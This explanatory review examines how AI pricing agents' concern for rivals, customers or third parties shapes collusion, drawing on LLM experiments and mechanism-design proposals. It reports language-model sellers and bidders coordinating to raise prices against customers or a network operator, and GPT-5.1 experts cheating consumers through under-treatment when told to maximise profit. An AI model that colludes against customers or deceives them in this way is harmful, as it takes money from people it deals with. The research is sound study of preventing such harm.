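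In the four-cell prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Without envy or guilt, cooperating is therefore better if 2κ > 1 − κ, or κ > 1/3. This threshold doesn't depend on what the agent expects its partner to do.

| Fitted weight | GPT-4o | People |
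|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Universalising (κ) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A guilt weight of 0.61 is extreme. If an agent that is ahead hands over one point, its lead shrinks by two. This reduces its guilt by 1.22, more than the one point it gave up. The agent should therefore give points away until both have the same number, whereas a person with the guilt weight fitted to people should keep them.

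Such weights would be bad news for customers if they carried over to a market. In the running example, the formula for envious and guilty sellers gives a range of prices from which neither seller wants to move. The weights fitted to people allow any price from 37 to 46. Those fitted to GPT-4o allow 39 to 61, which reaches past the joint-profit price of 55. (Both ranges leave out the small κ.)

Lu and colleagues warn against treating the weights as the model's real motives. GPT-4o cooperated about equally often whatever the payoffs were, so it may just follow a rule to cooperate when possible. It also predicted that its partners would cooperate much less than it did.

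GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and later models can behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that reason before answering, almost never cooperated in the same games, except when they had to accept or refuse a proposed split. How much a model cooperates with a partner therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

### Training a model to ask "what if everyone did this?"

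GPT-4o didn't behave stably when told to be purely self-interested or to weigh self-interest against the Kantian question. It cooperated a lot under either instruction. Lu and colleagues therefore trained two versions of it, each on 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Each example showed the calculation and ended with the best strategy for the chosen utility.

The "rational" version learned from examples in which only its own payoff counted, and the "moral" version from examples with κ set to 0.5. Neither set included envy or guilt.

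The training partly worked. The fitted κ rose to 0.41 in the moral version, and the guilt weight fell from 0.61 to 0.22 in the rational one. But the moral version still had a guilt weight of 0.44, and the rational one had an unintended κ of 0.17. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rational version never cooperated when it moved second but always cooperated when it moved first, even though that was a bad choice given its stated expectations.

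This utility does not include consumers. When a seller asks "what if everyone did this?", it is asking what would happen if all sellers charged the same price, and the price that would then maximise its profit is the monopoly price.

Take a quantity-setter at the selfish outcome that considers producing 29 units instead of 30. The cut would cost it 1 if its rival's output stayed the same, but if the rival made the same cut, each would gain 28. With κ at 0.5, the seller averages the two, so the cut is worth 13.5 to it, almost the same as the 14 it is worth to a seller that counts half of its rival's profit. When both sellers universalise, each produces

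90 / (3 + κ)

which is the formula for a weight on rivals, with κ in place of λ. This kind of moral concern among sellers has the same effect on the price as sympathy between them. At κ = 0.5 the price is 48.6 instead of 40.

The equivalence also holds between two similar price-setters. Lu and colleagues used the market from Calvano and colleagues, where selfish sellers charge 1.47 in a single round and a monopolist charges 1.93. Two sellers with κ = 0.5 should charge 1.71.

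### The moral sellers charged less

Each pair of sellers played three 300-round games under each of two instructions. One instruction stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds. The last column shows consumer surplus per 100 potential buyers if both sellers charged that average. This surplus would be 71.5 at the single-round price and 32.7 at the monopoly price.

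| Instruction and pair | Price | Relative to single-round price | Relative to monopoly price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit: two GPT-4o | 1.838 | +0.365 | −0.087 | 39.3 |
| Long-run profit: two rational | 1.726 | +0.253 | −0.199 | 48.6 |
| Long-run profit: two moral | 1.639 | +0.166 | −0.286 | 56.2 |
| Undercutting: two GPT-4o | 1.528 | +0.055 | −0.397 | 66.4 |
| Undercutting: two rational | 1.475 | +0.002 | −0.450 | 71.3 |
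| Undercutting: two moral | 1.436 | −0.037 | −0.489 | 75.0 |

The moral pair charged less than the rational pair under both instructions, although the utility predicts that it would charge more. Across all three pairs, the price fell as the fitted κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17 to 0.41, again contrary to the prediction.

Lu and colleagues say the moral sellers' low prices fit a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. This explanation works only if "everyone" includes the buyers. If it means only the two sellers, a seller with this preference should want both to charge the monopoly price, because each then earns about 34, compared with about 21 when both charge 1.436.

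The model may have interpreted the question "what if everyone did this?" more broadly than the formula does. The worked examples gave it a way of reasoning in words, and in ordinary language "everyone" includes more people than the two firms. Training on games also changed GPT-4o's behaviour outside games. For example, it became better at resisting attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. Training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas might therefore also make a model more considerate towards customers.

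The mixed pairs count against this reading. When a moral seller faced a rational one, the moral seller charged slightly more under both instructions (1.683 against 1.656, and 1.490 against 1.483). A seller holding its price down for buyers' sake should have charged less. The moral pair also gave up little profit for customers when the instruction favoured high prices, leaving them with 56.2, which is 15 less than under single-round competition.

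A more mundane explanation is that the training made the model less responsive. Moral sellers tended to settle on a price and stay there, so they reacted less to either instruction. They may also never have applied the universalising calculation to prices, since every example they learned from was a choice between two actions with all the payoffs listed. With only three runs per pair, a gap of 0.04 between rational and moral sellers is weak evidence of a real difference. Changing the instruction moved prices by 0.20 to 0.31, more than twice the largest difference between the rational and moral pairs.

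The Bonn experiment suggests a better test, which is to add a bystander to the prisoner's dilemma on which these models trained and vary how much cooperation harms the bystander. If the moral model follows its utility function, it will cooperate just as often as the harm rises, because the function doesn't include the bystander's payoff. If it cooperates less, its concern extends beyond the payoffs in the function. Comparing it with the original GPT-4o would show whether the training contributed to that concern.

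### Pedestrians get more consideration than customers

Lu and colleagues also gave the models a dilemma in which a self-driving car can either stay on course and kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. GPT-4o and both trained versions, including the one that learned to maximise its own payoff, chose swerving as the moral action every time, compared with 74–79% of people.

The models gave different answers about which car they would buy. In a second scenario, with 20 pedestrians, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives.

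| Willingness to buy the life-saving car | With a family member aboard | With a coworker aboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Rational version | 20 | 88 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 |
| People (read off a published graph) | 27 | 37 |

The moral version gave the pedestrians the same weight no matter who was in the car. The rational version mostly stopped saving them when a relative was a passenger, although it still called saving them the right thing to do.

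This apparent concern for outsiders probably didn't spread from concern for partners. GPT-4o had it before the extra training, and Lu and colleagues suspect it comes from OpenAI's earlier safety training. The moral version's training kept the ratings steady without raising them.

The question also explicitly mentions the pedestrians, how many there are and that they will die. In the pricing task, buyers appear only as a quantity that falls when the price rises. A model may well give weight to harm that a prompt describes but overlook the same harm when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the pedestrian result is weak evidence about pricing.

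### Cooperative instructions and a missing seller

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied models instructed to cooperate. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played a quantity-setting game like the running example and a game where they bid for shares of a network's capacity. The agents settled on the selfish outcome when the prompt told each one to consider only the current round. They learned to keep their bids low when the prompt explained that everyone would gain by bidding less, and suggested matching cooperative bids and punishing high ones.

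The researchers describe the agents' choices with a familiar formula, in which each agent maximises

own payoff + θ × others' estimated payoffs − a penalty for choosing differently from the others

Here θ is a weight on rivals, like λ. θ tended to drift towards 1 between similar agents. Yao and colleagues say the agents then reach the "social welfare" solution, which they define as the highest total payoff for the agents.

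In the two-bidder version, each agent values the whole network at 2. Two selfish agents bid 0.50 each, get half the network each and keep 0.50 each after paying. If both bid 0.10, they still get half each, but they keep 0.90. Their combined payoff rises from 1 to 1.80, and the network operator's income falls from 1 to 0.20. The bidders' shares are worth 2 in total in both cases, so all of the gain in "social welfare" is money that the operator no longer receives, as in a cartel of bidders.

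The prompt encourages this behavior by promising higher payoffs "for all of you", meaning the bidders, without mentioning what the operator loses. An agent that follows this instruction does what its user asked, so the experiment can't show whether it would have refrained if the prompt had described the operator's loss.

Prices can also be high without cooperative instructions, as Bichler and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Flash. Selfish play in a one-off game, like o3-mini's, doesn't guarantee low prices in a repeated one.

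Yao and colleagues also used the agents' written reasoning and choices to work out what makes θ rise and fall. It is close to zero if an agent can see only the combined actions of the others. It shrinks as the last round approaches and collapses when another agent stops cooperating. Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drives a model, but on this account the agents respond with concern when they see cooperation from someone who can continue or withdraw it. The network operator makes no bids, so it cannot earn that concern.

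## Ways to count the outsiders, and what each costs

Concern for partners doesn't reliably extend to customers, so protecting customers takes a separate measure. A designer can include customers' welfare in the reward or penalise agents for harming them. A regulator can charge sellers for the harm, or leave the agents selfish and make collusion harder. Each of these has worked in some model or simulation, but most need information that may not be available to anyone.

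### A weight on consumers

The *weight on consumers* (μ) is how much a seller counts consumer surplus relative to its own profit. In the running example, one more unit lowers the price by 1, which saves buyers 1 on each of the Q units they buy. A seller with weight μ counts that as a gain of μQ. If this gain goes into the earlier condition for a seller's best output and all n sellers produce the same amount, each produces

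q = 90 / (n + 1 + λ(n − 1) − μn)

For two sellers, this is 90/(3 + λ − 2μ). The table shows the resulting prices.

| μ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 48.6 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 40 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A price of 0 means that the sellers give the product away. (The formula would go below zero there, but buyers never want more than 100 units.)

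A weight of μ = λ(n − 1)/n exactly cancels the effect of λ. Two sellers that share all their profit need a μ of 0.5 to return to the selfish price of 40, and five such sellers need 0.8. To bring the price down to cost, two sellers need a μ of (1 + λ)/2, which is 1 if they share all their profit and 0.5 if they share none.

Sellers that ignore each other need a lower μ because much of what buyers gain from extra output comes out of the rival's profit. A seller with λ = 1 counts that loss, but λ = 0 leaves it out, which in effect makes the rival an outsider. Above μ = 0.5, sellers that ignore each other keep expanding output even though the price is already below cost. With both weights at 1, a euro counts the same whoever gets it, and profit plus surplus reaches 4,050, the most this market can produce.

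At that point the sellers earn nothing, so they can't pay for a building or a software licence. A designer who wants them to stay in business has to choose a smaller μ or find the money elsewhere.

### Caring about customers can pay

Unlike concern for a rival, concern for customers can raise a seller's profit even if the other seller stays selfish. If one seller has μ = 1/3 and the other is selfish, the caring seller produces 45 units, the selfish one cuts back to 22.5, and the price falls to 32.50. The caring seller earns 1,012.50 instead of 900, and its rival's profit drops to 506.25. Caring commits the seller to a high output, so its rival earns the most by producing less. In this market, any μ between 0 and 0.6 earns the seller more than selfishness would.

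Economists have studied such pairings for some time. Goering (2007), in *The strategic use of managerial incentives in a non-profit firm mixed duopoly*, modelled competition between an ordinary company and a non-profit firm whose objective is its profit plus its stakeholders' surplus. In *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives* (Kopel and Brand, 2012), two firms each choose how much to produce, and one of them maximises profit plus a share of consumer surplus.

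*Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2017) lets every firm choose its own weight. It mentions the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 set up a unit for the poorest countries and rewarded it for sales volume instead of profit. Its prices there fell sharply, and competitors copied the strategy.

When both sellers can do this, neither gains. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formula gives each of two sellers a weight of about 0.22. In the running example, the price then falls to 29.7 and each seller earns 693, less than if both had stayed selfish. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, but customers benefit from the lower price as long as both sellers stay in business.

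Two sellers that compete in caring about customers may not both survive. Suppose each seller has fixed costs of 800. Two selfish sellers would each have 100 left after covering these costs, but two that compete in caring about customers can't cover them, so one leaves. With no rival to take sales from, the survivor stops caring about customers and charges 55. Consumer surplus is then 1,012.50, compared with 1,800 under two selfish sellers. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm report a similar example in which consumers end up worse off in the long run although total welfare rises. They also show that an established monopolist may adopt a weight on consumers just to keep a competitor out.

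All this assumes that sellers choose quantities. A seller that sets prices has less reason to care about customers unilaterally, because its rival will usually respond to a lower price by cutting its price too.

### Language models told to care about the customer

Erlei and Meub (2026) tested instructions of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They simulated a market for expert services, such as car repair, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. Four experts competed for four consumers, and all eight were copies of the model.

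Each consumer had a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and gained 10 if an expert solved it. A small treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while a large one cost 6 and solved either kind. An expert could provide a small treatment for a large problem, sell a large treatment to someone who didn't need it, or charge for a large treatment after providing a small one. Consumers who stayed away got 1.60.

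One group of experts were told to maximise their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between expert and consumer, and a third to maximise the total payoff of the two. The table gives averages over 15 markets of 16 rounds each, in which consumers couldn't recognise an expert from one round to the next. "Under-treatment" is the rate at which experts chose the small treatment for a large problem. "Efficiency" is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

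| Experts' goal | Price paid | Under-treatment | Expert's income per round | Consumer's income per round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | | | | | |
| Own payoff | 3.95 | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 50% |
| Fairness | 4.37 | 2% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 89% |
| Total payoff | 3.43 | 6% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 87% |
| **Consumers can verify the treatment** | | | | | |
| Own payoff | 2.67 | 97% | 0.54 | 1.93 | 20% |
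| Fairness | 5.80 | 0% | 0.85 | 4.04 | 75% |
| Total payoff | 4.27 | 3% | 0.31 | 5.56 | 95% |

Consumers did at least twice as well when experts had to consider them, mostly because the experts became honest. Price was a poor measure of how well consumers did, because under both sets of rules they paid more to fair experts than to selfish ones and still ended up better off.

The experts told to maximise the total payoff lost money when there were no rules. That instruction made losses likely, because a price only moves money from consumer to expert. It leaves the total unchanged, so the goal doesn't stop an expert from charging less than its costs.

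In theory, letting consumers verify the treatment should be enough to make selfish experts honest. An expert that earns the same margin on both treatments has no reason to cheat, and consumers should avoid experts whose margins differ. But as a consumer, GPT-5.1 mostly looked for low prices. Selfish experts kept cheating, and efficiency fell from 50% to 20%. Verification did help considerate experts cover their costs, though, and the fair ones earned more than the selfish ones.

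A stricter rule, which required experts to solve the problem, worked better in single-round markets. Every consumer bought under this rule, whatever the experts' goal was, while most of these markets collapsed without it. Selfish experts still overcharged when the rule applied, which moved money from consumers to experts without reducing the total.

Erlei and Meub gave all the experts in a market the same goal, so their results don't show whether one fair expert could survive among selfish ones. The instructions also mentioned the consumer but not the other experts, so the experiment tests a weight on consumers without any weight on rivals.

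### Penalising harm to whoever may be affected

A weight on consumers requires the designer to know that consumers are the ones at risk. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, developed a reward for agents that don't know who else is around. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

reward = a × own reward + c × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a guess about how much future reward someone else could get from the state the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability of that guess. The *caring coefficients* a and c set the balance between the agent's reward and everyone else's. In the workshop example, an agent that carries a shared tool all day after finishing with it prevents others from working. The added term gives the agent a reason to put the tool back.

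They also propose a version that counts only the worst-off party and another that counts only harm. In the harm-only version, the agent loses reward when a party's value falls below its starting level but gains none when the value rises above it.

The choice between these versions can reverse the result. In the earlier example with smoke, the sellers' move to joint profit cost consumers 787.50 and saved the neighbours 900. With a probability of one half for each group, the added term changes as follows, before the coefficient c:

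| Version | Change in the added term |
|---|---|
| Average | +56.25 |
| Worst-off party | +900 |
| Harm only | −393.75 |

The average and worst-off versions reward the sellers for restricting output. Only the harm-only version discourages it.

The harm-only version also avoids the problem of zero profit. If the sellers start at a price of 40 and the penalty counts only losses to consumers, any weight of at least λ/2 keeps the price at 40. A larger weight doesn't lower it, because the sellers get no reward for making consumers better off. But if the sellers were already charging 55 when the designer recorded the starting level, the penalty doesn't lower that price either.

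The method fits markets poorly in other ways. In its basic form, the other parties act only after the agent has finished. In another version, they act at the same time as the agent but follow fixed policies, whereas competing sellers keep learning from each other.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns that a side-effect penalty can make an agent worse at its main task, which may tempt developers to cut corners on safety to get ahead of competitors.

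### Charging agents for the harm they cause

A tax leaves the agent's goal selfish but changes what its actions cost. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, this requires an authority that can price each unit of harm fairly accurately and collect the money.

For sellers, the authority also has to know how strongly they compete. In the running example, smoke damage is 60 per unit and the best total output is 30 units. A tax of 60 on two selfish sellers reduces their output to 20, because they already limit output to keep the price up. The right tax for them is 45. If the sellers have a λ of 1, the right tax is 30, so a tax set for selfish sellers would be too high once they care about each other.

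Protecting customers requires a subsidy rather than a tax, because the harm comes from sellers making too few units. A subsidy of 45 per unit would get two selfish sellers to lower their price to 10, and would cost taxpayers 4,050.

With tradable permits, the authority doesn't have to price the harm. It limits the total harm and lets agents buy and sell the right to cause it, but it still has to choose the limit.

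Under payment rules, the affected parties also put a value on the harm to them. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, everyone reports a value for each option, and the authority picks the option with the highest total. Each party then pays the amount by which its presence made the others worse off.

Suppose a factory would gain 100 by discharging waste into a river, and two villages value clean water at 40 and 30. The discharge goes ahead because 100 is more than 70, and the factory pays 70, the value the villages lose. The factory has no reason to lie about its gain. Reporting more than 100 wouldn't change its payment, and reporting less than 70 would prevent a discharge that is worth more to it than the payment.

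The villages don't receive the 70, because then each would have a reason to exaggerate its loss. If the factory's gain is only 60, the river stays clean, but the villages have to pay. The first village's report changes the outcome, so the factory loses 60 and the second village avoids a loss of 30. The first village owes the difference, 30. By the same calculation, the second village owes 20. The rule charges people for the harm they do to others by objecting to pollution. It picks the option with the largest total value, regardless of who had a right to the river.

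### Making it harder to collude

The other approach leaves outsiders out of the reward and relies on competition to protect them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) penalises agents during training for reacting to a rival's price cut. Its definition of collusion includes a third party who ends up worse off than under ordinary selfish play.

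The penalty grows with the difference between how an agent acts after its rival has cooperated and how it acts after its rival has cheated, so an agent that ignores its rival's past actions loses nothing. Suppose a seller charges a high price 90% of the time after its rival has cooperated and 20% of the time after its rival has cheated, and a low price otherwise. The distance between the two patterns is 0.7, and the seller loses 0.7 times a penalty strength.

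Without the threat of retaliation, each seller should have an incentive to undercut, but two sellers might still get stuck at a high price if neither ever tries a lower one. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore also feed each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts and no one retaliates. In the market from Calvano and colleagues, the penalty and the invented experiences together reduced the profit gain of Q-learning sellers from 88% to almost zero at a penalty strength of 0.2, and the price settled at 1.47. The penalty alone had a partial effect, and the invented experiences alone had almost none. The combination also worked for three sellers and for sellers that set quantities instead of prices, at a strength of 0.5. It substantially reduced collusion between sellers that used neural networks.

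The mathematical guarantee covers only two-player cases in which high prices depend on punishment. It is not known whether the method works when high prices come from shared mistakes. The method also offers little protection against prosocial rewards, because these can raise prices in a single round, with no retaliation to penalise.

In Harvest, the same penalty could do damage, because the fines that protected the orchard were also retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest defining cheating so that the penalty applies only to coordination that harms third parties, but the designer then has to know which coordination does.

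When language models set prices, a regulator can change the prompt, the profits or the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested all three on two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1. It used two prompts from Fish and colleagues, one stressing long-run profit and the other stressing undercutting. The last column assumes 100 potential buyers and that both sellers charged the average price.

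| Measure | Price, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Consumer surplus, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 48.2 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.45 | 61.4 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 68.2 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | – |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents' feedback showed only a lower profit, and they gave no clear sign of identifying the cause, but their prices fell to near the competitive level of 1.47. Calculating the damages to deduct required the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

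The third seller had the largest effect, although it didn't undercut aggressively. Its prices varied around 1.47. The competitive price with it in the market is about 1.38, and both pairs charged less than 1.38. Garra ran each version only seven times with one model and describes the results as exploratory.

A person who sets prices by hand can disrupt a group of algorithms too. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study N sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make. They assume the person earns about as much over time as the best fixed price would have earned. If a seller with no more than the median profit switches to such a strategy, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N of the highest possible price. This limit is 33% for ten sellers but 85% for two, where collusion is easiest. The result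 also fails if the algorithms can adapt to whoever has switched.

### Competition law for agents

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, look for AI equivalents of the tools authorities use against human cartels. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. One of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. A platform could similarly deduct points from colluding agents, restrict what they can do, or spare the first to report the others. In one simulation they describe, penalizing platforms that charged more than the market average brought collusion between Q-learners close to zero.

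Some of these tools work poorly on learning agents. It is hard to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused a high price. A company can also replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy. If penalties are too broad, agents may avoid useful cooperation as well as harmful cooperation, and Idowu and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

An auditor could find λ by reading a seller's reward function, without inferring it from prices. For a language model, the auditor would read the prompt, but would miss any concern for rivals that the model had learned in training. Shared pricing software is the obvious thing to audit. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued one supplier, RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

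### People who send no reward signal

A designer can read the payoffs of a learning agent's co-players from the game. Customers and neighbours have no such payoffs, which may seem to rule out counting them.

To account for its customers, a seller only needs to know how consumer surplus changes between the prices it might charge, which it can learn from its sales. It doesn't need to know the most any customer would pay. In the running example, buyers take 60 units at a price of 40 and 45 units at 55. If demand falls steadily in between, they buy an average of 52.5 units over that range, so the higher price costs them 15 × 52.5, or 787.50.

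*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) points to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. This doesn't help with people whose behaviour doesn't reveal the harm, such as neighbours who breathe the smoke but can't afford to move. Somebody has to measure that harm separately. A designer can then add these people to the model as an agent that takes no actions but has a payoff, as *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* does for a shared resource.

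### Choosing the weights, and getting them wrong

Someone also has to decide how much each group counts. For two sellers that share their profits, the choice of the weight μ can put the price anywhere between 55 and 10, and no experiment can show which price is right. Using consumer surplus also involves a judgement, because it measures benefits by what people are willing to pay and so gives more weight to the wishes of rich buyers. But leaving consumers out also gives them a weight of zero, which few people would defend if they had to state it.

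Errors in estimating consumer surplus move the price more when the intended price is closer to cost. If λ and μ are both 1 and the sellers' estimate is 20% too low, the price is 25 instead of 10. If the estimate is 20% too high, they give the product away. With μ at 0.5, the same errors only move the price from 40 to 43.8 or 35.7. A designer with poor estimates therefore has a reason to aim for the selfish price of 40 instead of the ideal price of 10.

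Agents can also exploit these schemes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent might never finish its task if the penalty for harm arrives only at the end. They prove that this won't happen if every step reduces the agent's reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A harm-only penalty also gives sellers a reason to raise their prices before the designer records the starting level.

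Two parties can defeat the payment rule by lying together, although neither could do so alone. If each village claims that clean water is worth 101 to it, the river stays clean even when the factory would gain 100. Neither village pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have kept the river clean. The proof that honesty is each party's best strategy also assumes that each party cares only about its own payoff, so prosocial rewards can undermine the rule by giving insiders a reason to lie for each other.

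### The next group outside

Adding one group to the rewards can make another group worse off. The table shows what happens in the market with smoke as the sellers' rewards cover more people, all weighted equally.

| Whose payoffs the sellers count | Output | Profit plus consumer surplus | Smoke damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Both sellers' | 45 | 3,037.50 | 2,700 | 337.50 |
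| Sellers' and buyers' | 90 | 4,050 | 5,400 | −1,350 |
| Sellers', buyers' and neighbours' | 30 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 450 |

Counting the buyers removes all the harm of the cartel but produces the worst total of the four, because the reward still leaves out the neighbours. By that total, the cartel does better than selfish sellers, and both do better than sellers that care about their customers.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues try to avoid choosing whom to count by not naming the people affected, but their agent still ignores any interest that its list of guesses leaves out. The reward also doesn't have to include every group. If the sellers fully count each other and the buyers, a tax of 60 per unit leads them to make the ideal 30 units even if they know nothing about the neighbours, though the tax authority then has to know about the smoke.
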